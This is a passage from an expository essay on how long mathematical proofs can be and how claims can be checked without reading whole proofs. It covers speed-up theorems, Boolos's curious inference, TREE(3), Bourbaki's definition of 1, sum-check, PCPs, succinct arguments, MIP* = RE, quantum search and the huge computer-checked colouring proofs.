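ZFC also has a short proof that G is provable. If G is false, it has a proof by definition. If G is true, the exhaustive check proves it. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* describes such examples as Parikh sentences, after the logician Rohit Parikh. This short proof does not prove G itself, because getting from "ZFC proves G" to G requires trusting ZFC, and ZFC's axioms do not include a statement that ZFC is trustworthy.

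### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Gödel announced a much more general result. Second-order arithmetic extends Peano arithmetic with sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. According to Gödel, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, each system has a theorem with a proof of k steps in the next system up but no proof of f(k) steps or fewer in the original system.

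Gödel never published a proof. Buss credits Andrzej Mostowski (1952) and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski (1971) with proving the version that counts symbols instead of steps. In 1994, Buss proved that some infinite families of theorems need only a fixed number of steps in the higher system, but no fixed number is enough in the lower one.

Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument that no computable function limits how much longer proofs can be without a new axiom. Take a consistent system T that includes basic arithmetic, and an axiom A that T does not prove. Once A is added to T, the statement "A or φ" has a very short proof for any sentence φ. If a computable function limited how much longer the proofs in T could be, we could calculate a length within which T must prove "A or φ" if it proves it at all. A machine could then decide whether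 φ follows from T and the negation of A by checking every derivation up to that length. But no machine can decide what follows from a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, so no such function exists.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes machine-checked proofs of this theorem and of length bounds for sentences like G.

The new axiom need not be deep, or even true. Unless ZFC already proves its own inconsistency, adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" also shortens some proofs by an amount that no computable function bounds. Contradictory axioms shorten proofs the most, because every statement follows from a contradiction in a few lines. Short proofs are therefore not evidence that the axioms are true.

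Pudlák concludes, discouragingly, that even showing that an open conjecture such as P ≠ NP has no proof of practical length in standard set theory might not fully explain why it remains unproved. It would explain why nobody had found a proof in that theory. But a short proof might still exist once we add the axiom that set theory is consistent, and we would still not know why nobody had found that one.

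### Boolos's curious inference

The theorems in these arguments are artificial. In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published an example that looks like an exercise from a logic course. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out its five premises. In ordinary notation, three of them describe a function f:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

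The other two premises are that 1 has some property D, and that x + 1 has it whenever x does. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The function grows very quickly: f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The obvious proof goes from D(1) to D(2), D(3) and so on until it reaches D(f(5, 5)). In first-order logic, "for all" and "there exists" apply to individual objects but not to sets or properties. Boolos proved that every derivation of D(f(5, 5)) in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, and concluded that writing one out is "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility".

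In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all sets, the proof takes a page or so. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then has four steps:

- N is closed under f(1, x), meaning that f(1, x) is in N whenever x is. This is because f(1, 1) is 2, and each increase in x adds 2 to the result.
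- If N is closed under f(n, x), it is also closed under f(n + 1, x), because f(n + 1, 1) is 2 and each later value comes from applying f(n, x) to the one before.
- By induction, f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5).
- The things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D, including f(5, 5).

Ketland divided this argument into fourteen lemmas, or intermediate results, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL quickly verified each one. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that automated provers could discover the lemmas on their own if a person supplied one or two definitions, such as that of an inductive set. One prover needed only a few milliseconds with a single definition, but none could yet solve the problem without this help.

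First-order lemmas do not make the first-order proof short enough to write down. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the lemma needed is about all properties, which first-order logic cannot express. Adding suitable axioms about sets does allow a short proof. ZFC is itself a first-order theory, and with its sets one can briefly prove that Boolos's conclusion follows from his premises. We can therefore know that a first-order derivation from the five premises exists, although nobody could ever write it down.

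### Friedman's finite trees

Harvey Friedman found statements about finite objects that need enormous proofs even in fairly strong systems. His best-known example concerns sequences of trees, which are branching diagrams that grow from a root. Each vertex has one of k labels. The first tree may have only one vertex, the second at most two, and so on. No tree may fit inside a later one in a way that matches the labels and how the branches meet. TREE(k) is the length of the longest possible sequence.

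With one label, the sequence stops after one tree. With two labels, it can have three trees: a single vertex labelled 1, a pair of joined vertices labelled 2, and a single vertex labelled 2. With three labels, the sequence must still end, but its maximum length, TREE(3), is far too large to write out even as a tower of powers.

The statement "TREE(3) exists" means that some finite length is too long for any such sequence. Strictly finite methods can in principle prove this by listing all the sequences. According to Friedman's *Sigma01/optimal/size* (2006), in the system ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI, any proof that TREE(3) exists has at least 2^[1000] symbols, where 2^[1000] is a tower of 1,000 2s. A tower of five 2s is already 2^65536, or about 10^19728. ACA₀ extends Peano arithmetic with the sets of numbers that arithmetical formulas define, and Π¹₂-BI adds a form of induction along certain infinite orderings,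 restricted to Π¹₂ statements.

If the system can prove in 2^[1000] symbols or fewer that a Turing machine halts when started from a blank tape, then that machine's running time is less than TREE(3). A machine that tries each length in turn and stops at TREE(3) takes at least TREE(3) steps, so any proof in the system that it halts must be longer than 2^[1000] symbols.

Friedman sketched this proof in a message to a mailing list. A 1985 paper by Rick Smith gave the same bound for an earlier version with six labels, and *Clarification of Smith Article* (Friedman, 2006) corrects the details of that paper's argument.

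Removing the restriction to Π¹₂ statements gives the system ACA₀ + BI. In a second message under the same title, Friedman estimates that the shortest proof in this system that TREE(3) exists has at most about a trillion symbols. ZFC includes everything in ACA₀ + BI, so its shortest proof is not astronomically long either. The proof is physically out of reach only in weaker systems, even though TREE(3) itself is too large to write out.

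### Proving that no short contradiction exists

By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. But for each n, it can prove that no ZFC derivation of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, if this is true. A proof that checks every such derivation would have length exponential in n. In 1986 Pavel Pudlák found proofs whose length grows only as a fixed power of n.

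His method uses a definition of truth. No formula of set theory can define truth for all its statements, but for any limit on complexity, some formula defines truth for the statements below that limit. ZFC can then prove that the relevant axioms are true, that each rule of inference derives only true statements from true statements, and that "0 = 1" is not true. The same method gives a proof of G whose length is some fixed power of 10^130, which is much shorter than the exhaustive check but still too long to store.

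Friedman and Pudlák also proved that, for some constant ε greater than 0, every such proof has more than n^ε symbols. For systems with an extra rule for naming objects, Pudlák later raised this minimum to a constant times n/(log n)². If we ignore the constant, a proof ruling out contradictions of up to 10^122 symbols would need at least about 10^117 symbols, far more than Lloyd's 10^90 bits of storage in matter and radiation.

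*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that Gödel's second theorem follows from this minimum. If a system could prove its own consistency, substituting any particular n into that result would give a proof for that n with only about as many symbols as it takes to write n, far fewer than n^ε when n is large. Adding consistency as an axiom shortens the proofs in the same way.

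### Shorter proofs of the same theorems

A change of axioms can shorten proofs of one kind of statement without making any more statements of that kind provable. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZFC with classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets, but it proves the same statements about sets as ZFC. Pudlák compared the lengths of proofs in GB and ZFC that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within 2_n symbols, where 2_n is a tower of n 2s. The length of the shortest proof grows at most as a fixed power of n in GB, but is at least (2_n)^ε in ZFC, for some constant ε > 0.

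GB is consistent if ZFC is, but this gives less assurance to a reasoner with limited memory, because turning a proof in GB into one in ZFC can lengthen it by a tower of exponentials. If GB had a contradiction that people could find, the corresponding contradiction in ZFC might still be too long for anyone to write.

Even in a very weak theory, the length of a proof can depend heavily on how one states the axioms. Presburger arithmetic covers the addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) compares two sets of axioms for it that have the same consequences. For a certain sequence of theorems, the length of a proof of the i-th theorem grows as a fixed power of i with one set, and at least as fast as 2^(2^(i^ε)), for some ε greater than 0, with the other.

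Adopting an ordinary theorem as an axiom can also shorten proofs. If we colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, Ramsey's theorem for pairs guarantees an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. Adding this theorem to a weak system called RCA₀* shortens the proofs of some simple statements by a tower of exponentials (Kowalik, 2025, *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory*). The chain–antichain principle, a consequence of Ramsey's theorem for pairs, gives no such reduction.

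### What lemmas save

Lemmas can shorten a proof as much as new axioms can, without adding assumptions. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that any first-order proof can be rewritten without lemmas, using only parts of the statement it proves, though with different terms in place of the variables. In the late 1970s, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that removing the lemmas can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials.

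Pudlák's example resembles Boolos's. Suppose 0 has some property I, and x + 1 has it whenever x does. We want to prove that a huge number has property I. Without lemmas, we have to go up one number at a time. But we can define a new property J:

J(x) means that for every y, if I(y) then I(y + 2^x).

J(0) is true because it means only that I(y) implies I(y + 1). If J(x) is true, so is J(x + 1), because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice. Setting y = 0 shows that J(x) implies I(2^x).

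J therefore has the same two features as I, so we can repeat the construction. From J we define a property K such that K(x) implies J(2^x), and hence I(2^(2^x)). After six rounds, starting from 0, we have proved I(2^65536). A few more rounds would add a page or two to the proof. Pudlák proved that a proof without lemmas needs at least as many lines as the number it reaches.

*Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) gives a formula that has a 253-line proof with lemmas. Resolution, a common method in automated provers, does not use lemmas containing "for all" or "there exists", and it needs at least 10^19200 clauses to prove the same formula.

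These savings come from stating lemmas in general terms. Simply proving a result once and citing it many times saves less, but it can still shorten a proof exponentially. If each of 400 lemmas uses the previous one twice, writing out every use produces 2^400 copies of the first, which is more than 10^120. Working mathematicians rely on this saving too. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) calculates that some proofs in Mathlib would be 2^300 to 2^450 (about 3 × 10^135) times longer without their lemmas.

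### Bourbaki's number 1

Definitions shorten the names of objects in the same way. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured this in Mathlib, where definitions build on other definitions in many layers. The written length of an entry stays about the same at every layer, but its fully expanded length, with every defined term replaced by basic symbols, grows exponentially with the number of layers.

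The best-known example of how long an expression can become without abbreviations is the definition of the number 1 by Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of mainly French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from set theory. The definition appears in a footnote in their 1956 volume. Bourbaki suggested that it would run to tens of thousands of symbols if written in full, according to the abstract of *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929* (Mathias, 2002). The true number of symbols is the one in the paper's title, and the expression also needs 1,179,618,517,981 links between symbols to make its meaning clear.

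Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, traces the length to Bourbaki's treatment of "there exists". Bourbaki had a symbol for "some object that satisfies R, if there is one". To say that there exists an x satisfying R, Bourbaki replaced every x in R with this description, which contains a copy of R. In Mathias's example, a formula has 50 symbols, and x occurs in it twice and y five times. Putting "there exists y" in front of it expands it to 300 symbols, 12 of which are x. Adding "there exists x" then replaces each of those 12 with a description of 301 symbols, for a total of 3,900. Adding them in the opposite order gives an equivalent statement with only 2,400 symbols.

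Bourbaki's 1956 edition treated an ordered pair as a basic notion, and the 1970 edition defined it in terms of sets. Using a program he wrote, Robert Solovay found that this change lengthens the definition of the number 1, written out in full, to about 2.4 × 10^54 symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Mathias calculates that at 4,000 symbols a page and 1,000 pages a book, the 1956 version would fill more than a million books and the 1970 version would fill 6 × 10^47.

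These lengths depend on how 1 is defined. Mathias found another definition in Bourbaki's language that takes only 176 symbols and 56 links. Most set theorists use a still simpler definition, the set whose only member is the empty set. Anyone who claims that something is too long to write down therefore has to specify the definitions and notation as well as the axioms.

### What could justify a stronger axiom?

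Lemmas and definitions add no assumptions, but a new axiom usually does. Assuming that ZFC is consistent shortens the proof of G by at least 10^130 symbols, but ZFC cannot prove that assumption. Granville quotes Gödel's remark that the truth of the axioms of mathematics "cannot be justified", and says that mathematicians adopt radically new starting points only for very important reasons.

Someone who believes that ZFC's axioms are true assumes little more by adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent. Valid reasoning from true statements never leads to a contradiction, so this person already has reason to believe the new axiom, and adding it lets them use that belief in a proof. This seems to be the best justification available, but it will not persuade anyone who regards ZFC as only a set of rules for manipulating symbols.

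Experience offers weaker support. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, but they have seen only derivations short enough for people or computers to handle. G might be false even if no contradiction in ZFC could fit inside the cosmological horizon, because the proof of G and the contradiction that followed from it might both be too long to store. Parikh described theories whose contradictions are all too long for anyone to find.

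A more cautious reasoner might ask only for a guarantee that nobody will ever find a contradiction. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a woman with ultrafinitist leanings, Ulphia, who doubts that "Peano arithmetic is consistent" has any meaning but trusts some weaker system. A proof in that system that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of feasible length would presumably convince her that looking for one was pointless. But Pudlák and others conjecture that the length of such proofs grows faster than any fixed power of the length up to which they rule out contradictions. If so, any proof she could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

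Pudlák made a similar conjecture about adding to a system T the axiom that T is consistent. As stated in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017), the conjecture is that T has no proofs, with length bounded by a fixed power of n, that the enlarged system is free of contradictions derivable in n or fewer symbols. It was still a conjecture in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026). Because it concerns growth as n increases, it would not determine how long the proof must be for any particular n. But if it holds for ZFC, someone who trusts only ZFC has no generally efficient way to check that adding the consistency axiom leads to no contradiction, even in derivations of limited length.

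## Checking a proof without reading all of it

Lemmas and stronger axioms shorten a proof. Computer scientists have also found ways to check a claim without shortening its proof, by reading only a few of the proof's symbols or by questioning someone who claims to know the answer. Aaronson (2013) writes in *Proofs* that complexity theory made proof "probabilistic, interactive, and cryptographic" in the 1980s and 1990s.

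A prover with a lot of computing power makes a claim and may be lying. A checker with little computing power tests the claim and accepts a small risk of error.

Suppose a prover claims that two networks of 10,000 points are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A checker could try every relabelling, but there are about 10^35,659 of them. Aaronson describes a much quicker test. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels at random, shows the result to the prover, and asks which network it came from. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly, but if they are the same, it can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 100 times in a row is about 1 in 10^30.

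This evidence depends partly on physics, because the checker's choices have to be random and the prover must be unable to spy on them. The checker also can't pass the evidence on, because an outsider who read the questions and answers would not know whether the two parties had agreed on them beforehand.

The prover doesn't need to try 10^35,659 relabellings either. Listing them all is only the most obvious way to prove that two networks differ. Aaronson notes that telling networks apart is usually easy in practice, and that there is strong evidence that short conventional proofs of the difference always exist.

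### The sum-check protocol

Other claims seem to require an enormous calculation from someone. The sum-check protocol lets a checker test a claimed total without adding up its terms. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, works through an example with the polynomial

g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz.

When x, y and z are each 0 or 1, there are eight combinations, and the values of g over all eight add up to 12. The prover claims this total, and the checker tests the claim one variable at a time.

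The prover first adds the terms over y and z, leaving x as a variable, and gets 8x³ + 2x + 1. The checker confirms that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12. It then picks a random value for x, say 2, at which the prover's polynomial equals 69. The prover must then show that the four terms with x = 2 add up to 69.

For these terms, the prover sends 34 + y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69 as required. The checker picks y = 3, which gives 37. The prover then sends 16 + 5z, whose values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 21, and these add up to 37. The checker picks z = 6, which gives 46, and computes g(2, 3, 6) itself. The result is also 46, so the checker accepts.

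Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 13. It would have had to start with a different polynomial, such as 8x³ + 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. At x = 2 this polynomial equals 71, so the prover would then have to defend another false total. Two different cubic polynomials agree at no more than three values of x, so a random choice of x will almost always leave a lying prover with a false claim. In the last round, the checker can calculate the right answer and see that the claim is false.

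In the full protocol, both parties replace every number with its remainder after division by a large prime p, and the checker picks its random values from 0 to p − 1. With v variables, none raised to a power higher than d, the checker accepts a false total with probability at most vd/p, which is 9/p in the example. Thaler says practical systems use fields of between 2^128 and 2^256 numbers.

The protocol saves nothing when there are eight terms. But each extra variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round.

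It can also check claims about logical formulas, such as the earlier 3-SAT formulas with 400 variables. We replace "a and b" with ab, "a or b" with a + b − ab, and "not a" with 1 − a. The resulting polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its values over all 2^400 combinations of 0s and 1s counts the combinations that make the formula true. A prover can therefore convince a checker that no combination makes the formula true, even though nobody knows a short conventional proof of this in general.

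If the variables appear 5,000 times in the formula and p is slightly larger than 2^400, the prover sends at most 5,400 numbers, or about 270 kilobytes. The risk of error is less than 2 × 10^-117. An ordinary laptop could do the checker's part.

The prover, by contrast, needs at least 2^400 operations to add up the terms directly, which is more than Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe so far. Memory is less of a problem, since the prover can keep a running total. A cleverer method of counting might need far fewer operations, but the protocol does not provide one.

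In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE by extending this method, which Carsten Lund and colleagues had devised. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a checker of every "yes" answer through this kind of questioning, while the checker's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE, discussed earlier with time loops, puts the same limit on memory but none on time. Thaler explains that IP contains no problems outside PSPACE because a computer with this memory limit can work through every possible conversation and calculate how often the best possible prover would succeed.

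The memory needed to decide sentences of WS1S, the language of Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem, grows like a tower of powers as the sentences get longer, so WS1S is outside PSPACE. Therefore, no single prover, even one with unlimited computing power, can convince a fast checker about WS1S sentences of every length.

### Reading a few random places

A checker might instead sample a written proof. If one line in a 13-million-line derivation is wrong, reading 2,000 random lines gives only about one chance in 6,500 of finding it. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) solves this by rewriting the derivation in a redundant form, so that any attempted proof of a false claim has errors in many places. The usual constructions rely on the same fact as sum-check, that two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point.

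The PCP theorem, which dates from the 1990s, applies to claims such as "this statement has a ZFC derivation of at most n symbols". *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) states that the checker reads a fixed number of places in a string offered as proof, however large n is, and chooses them using a number of random bits proportional to log n. If the claim is true, some string always passes, but if it is false, every string fails with at least some fixed probability. *State of the Art Report* (2023) gives that probability as 1/2 and reports that Johan Håstad reduced the number of bits read to three in 1997.

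The chance of accepting a false claim falls quickly as the checker repeats the test. Suppose each test reads 20 bits and misses a false claim half the time. After 100 tests with fresh random choices, the checker has read 2,000 bits, and the chance that a false claim has passed them all is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. The number of tests needed to reach this level of certainty doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

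The theorem guarantees only that the claim is true. An otherwise good proof with a few misprints could pass, which does no harm if we only want to know whether a derivation exists.

Someone still has to write the string, which normally requires having the original derivation first. The string is longer than the derivation, but its length is at most a fixed power of the derivation's length. The shortest ZFC proof of the sentence G from the previous section has at least 10^130 symbols. A checker could specify any position in a string of that length with about 432 bits, but the string would not fit inside the cosmological horizon.

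A prover could try to avoid storing the string by computing each bit when the checker asks for it. But a dishonest prover could then adjust its answers to suit the questions, and the guarantee would fail, so the checker needs some way to hold the prover to a single string.

### Succinct arguments

A prover can use a cryptographic hash function to commit to a long string by sending the checker one short code. The function turns any amount of data into a code of fixed length, such as 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same code. The prover divides its string into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the codes in pairs until one is left, which it sends to the checker. When the checker asks for a block, the prover also sends the codes needed to recompute the final one. For a string of 2^40 blocks, or about a trillion, that is 40 codes of 256 bits, or 1,280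 bytes.

The prover can do without a live checker by using the hash function to choose the questions. This produces a short file that anyone can check later, called a succinct non-interactive argument, or a SNARK if it also shows that the prover knows a solution. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025) defines "succinct" to mean that the file's length grows only as a power of the logarithm of the solution's length.

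An "argument" gives a weaker guarantee than a "proof". Thaler explains that convincing arguments for false statements exist, but finding one should take an impractical amount of computing. Some weakening is probably unavoidable. ZKProof (2020) reports strong evidence that questioning alone cannot give succinct proofs for every problem in NP.

How much computing is enough to prevent cheating depends on the cheater's resources. Blind search would find two inputs with the same 256-bit code after about 2^128, or 3 × 10^38, attempts. That is out of reach for present computers but far below the limit for the whole universe. With 1,500-bit codes and 1,000 tests, blind search would take around 10^150 steps even on a quantum computer, so a checker could guard against a cheater with the resources of the whole universe with little extra computation.

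Nobody has proved that blind search is the best attack. A general proof that secure hash functions exist would imply that P ≠ NP, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows that a widely trusted conjecture about difficulty can be wrong. The usual security analysis also treats the hash function's outputs as perfectly random. Some other systems assume that the discrete logarithm problem is hard, but a large quantum computer could solve it easily. Others need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge arguments.

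The checker avoids repeating the computation, but the prover has to perform it and do additional work. Thaler says that naive versions of these methods would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations. Researchers have since made them practical for many purposes, though they still require a lot of computation from the prover. *SettleFL* (2026) notes that the amount of work depends on the number of algebraic constraints needed to express the statement. *Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting* (2025) describes general-purpose systems as very slow for mathematical proofs because they encode every hardware operation performed while the program ran.

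These methods cannot compress every computation. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) considers programs that consult an outside source whose answers follow no known rule. If the checker consults the source far less often than the program did, a cheating prover can exploit the answers the checker never sees. Formal derivations avoid this problem because the axioms and rules determine whether each step is valid.

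Someone who had run Lean on all 13 million lines of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could in principle publish a short argument that Lean had accepted it. Readers would then rely on a cryptographic assumption instead of rerunning Lean. Around 2019, Aaronson wrote in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that the new kinds of proof were either purely theoretical or confined to cryptography, and that mathematicians did not use them in research. Lean is also being used to formalize the protocols behind such short arguments. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) reports that the Lean library ArkLib now contains formal versions of sum-check and several related protocols.

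### Two provers and the halting problem

A checker can also keep a prover honest by questioning a second prover separately, as a detective questions two suspects. In an example from Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), the provers claim to have divided the points of a huge network into two groups so that at least 90 per cent of the links run between the groups. The checker knows that if the claim is false, no division achieves more than 60 per cent.

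The checker picks a random link and asks each prover about one of its ends, chosen at random separately for each prover. The provers must name the same group if asked about the same end, and different groups otherwise. Honest provers pass at least 95 per cent of the time. If the claim is false and every point has the same number of links, the provers pass at most 90 per cent of the time, so repeating the test distinguishes the two cases. The checker's work grows only with the length of the labels on the points. The checker needs no cryptography, but it must be sure that the provers cannot communicate.

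With this method, a fast checker can verify claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long. Provers who share entangled particles still cannot send each other messages, but they can coordinate their answers in ways that no advance agreement could match. This can help them cheat, but Ji and colleagues proved that it also lets the checker verify far more claims, a result they state as MIP* = RE.

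MIP* is the class of problems for which entangled provers can convince a fast checker of every "yes" answer. RE is the class for which a Turing machine can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time, and it includes the halting problem. The theorem that MIP* = RE gives a way to turn any program into a game of questions and answers. If the program halts, the provers have a strategy that always wins. If it never halts, no strategy wins more than half the time. A checker who sees 100 wins in a row can therefore be almost certain that the program halts, even if halting would take longer than the universe could last.

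The proof starts with games that test whether a program halts within n steps. Ji and colleagues found a way to compress these games so that the checker can cover 2^n steps with nearly the same effort. They then constructed a game that is, in effect, its own compressed version, so it covers any number of steps.

The theorem does not give a practical way to solve the halting problem, because it assumes provers with unlimited computing power and does not explain how they would find out that a program halts. No computable function of the program's length can limit how much entanglement they would need. If one could, a computer could search every strategy up to that limit and solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. For some programs, the provers would therefore need more entangled particles than could fit inside the cosmological horizon.

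If the provers lose the game, that also doesn't show that the program never halts, since they may have played badly. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves a counterpart in which the provers could convince a checker that a program never halts. But they would have to share a more general kind of quantum system, which differs from the ordinary kind only if it is infinite. If the entropy inside the horizon is finite, no such system is available.

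For the six-state Busy Beaver champion, which researchers have already proved halts, ordinary mathematics has done better than any of these games.

### Proof by quantum process

With every method so far, the prover has either a written proof or a computation whose steps it could in principle have recorded. *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics* (Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini, 1999) argues that a quantum computer can establish a result without leaving any such record.

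A half-silvered mirror sends a photon along one of two routes, 0 or 1, with equal probability. With two of these mirrors in a row, a photon that enters on route 0 always leaves on route 1. It could leave on route 0 in two ways, by staying on route 0 throughout or by switching to route 1 and back, but the amplitudes of these, −1/2 and +1/2, cancel. A device that recorded the photon's route between the mirrors would prevent the cancellation, and the photon would then leave on each route half the time.

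Suppose a function f takes one bit and returns one bit, and we want to know whether f(0) = f(1). An ordinary computer has to evaluate f twice. A quantum device can evaluate f once, between the two mirrors, and the photon then leaves on route 1 if the two values are equal and on route 0 if they differ. The user learns whether the values are equal without learning either value.

Both values would be easy to write out here, but a large quantum computation can involve far too many paths to list. Deutsch and colleagues predict that quantum computers will prove theorems by methods nobody could check step by step, because the steps, if printed, would fill the observable universe many times over. They conclude that a proof is a physical process rather than a list of propositions.

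The prediction does not fit the best-known quantum algorithm, Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers. Once the computer has found the factors, anyone can multiply them together, and that multiplication is an ordinary proof. No one has proved that the results of other quantum computations lack short conventional proofs. Aaronson points out that even a proof that quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that ordinary computers cannot would imply that P ≠ PSPACE, which is also unproved.

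A failed search is a better example. Grover's algorithm searches 2^n candidates in about 2^(n/2) steps, so an error-free quantum computer could search all 500-bit strings for a derivation of some statement in about 2 × 10^75 steps. Anyone could check a derivation it found. If repeated searches found none, the user would have excellent evidence that none exists, but a line-by-line record of the failures would have 3 × 10^150 entries. Unless someone found a general argument that no such derivation exists, this would be the kind of knowledge Deutsch and colleagues describe.

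The example also suggests how much quantum computers would help. With 10^120 operations, and ignoring the operations needed for each check, an ordinary exhaustive search could cover derivations of about 400 bits. Grover's algorithm could cover about 800 bits, and no quantum algorithm can do much better without using some structure in the problem. In a lecture in April 2025, Aaronson said that quantum computers already seem to be slightly expanding the range of mathematical statements we can know. "Slightly" seems right, since the most obvious candidates are statements about the outputs of particular quantum circuits. In an abstract that August, Aaronson wrote that the larger expansion depends on getting scalable machines.

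This knowledge is only statistical, but repeating the check can make the chance of error as small as we like. Mathematicians already accept statistical evidence occasionally, as in a paper by Balister, Bollobás and Walters that a reader of Aaronson's post on the death of proof mentioned. The paper reduces a problem in probability to showing that a certain integral is large enough, then estimates the integral by random sampling. Aaronson replied to another reader that an error probability of 10^-200 would matter much less than the chance of a faulty random-number generator. It would also matter much less than the chance of a hardware fault in an ordinary proof checker.

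The more serious objection is that a mathematician would have to trust quantum mechanics. Deutsch and colleagues reply that we need physics to trust any computer. Nobody has tested a calculator on every sum it can do, so our confidence in the untested sums comes partly from understanding how the machine works. The same is true of brains, including a mathematician's memory of having checked the previous page.

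But some physical assumptions are safer than others. Anyone can recheck a written derivation on quite different machines, while every quantum computer that repeated the failed search would depend on interference among huge numbers of paths. Davies suspected that quantum mechanics might break down in such cases. Still, if a machine with thousands of error-corrected qubits kept factoring numbers correctly, we would have good reason to trust it on similar computations whose answers nobody could check.

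## What the largest checked proofs show

The longest proofs that computers have checked answer simple questions about colouring whole numbers. They are far too long for anyone to read, but checking them takes a negligible fraction of the computation physically possible in the universe.

### Colouring numbers

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. They proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825.

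The numbers up to 7,825 can be coloured in more than 10^2355 ways, so trying every colouring would far exceed the cosmic budget. Heule and colleagues instead wrote the problem as a logical formula like those in 3-SAT, with a true-or-false variable for the colour of each number. For each triple, one clause prevents all three numbers from being red and another prevents all three from being blue. Their programs took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processor cores, to show that no colouring satisfies the formula.

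A much smaller problem shows how such programs avoid trying every colouring. Suppose we want to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a + b = c (a and b may be the same number). If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, 3 must be blue. Then 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it cannot be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. The same argument with the colours swapped covers the case where 1 is blue, so no colouring works.

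In larger problems the program also has to guess some colours. Heule and colleagues divided the triples problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of certain numbers, and then divided those cases further. When a guess led to a contradiction, the program recorded a new clause that ruled out the combination of colours responsible. The proof consists mostly of these clauses. A checker can usually test a clause by assuming it is false and following the forced colours until they contradict each other. Another part of the proof shows that the million cases cover every colouring.

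The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, though its last step is easy to explain. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other colour. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't have either colour. Nobody knows a short argument that every valid colouring has this property.

In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) solved the five-colour version of the small problem about a + b = c. He proved that a valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 160 but not for those up to 161. The proof adds 11 trillion clauses in its main phase and takes up 2.18 petabytes compressed. Finding it took just over 14 processor-years, and converting and checking it took another 36. The checking program had its own formal proof of correctness.

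Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Biggest Mathematical Proof Ever* describes Heule's triples proof as the record in 2017, and *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) still uses it as a leading example of a proof beyond human checking. A later proof of similar type, in *Happy Ending* (2024), is smaller. It shows that any 30 points in the plane, with no three in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. This proof takes up 180 terabytes, but it would be only about a third as large as the triples proof if both were in the triples proof's format.

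### Comparing the proofs with the cosmic budget

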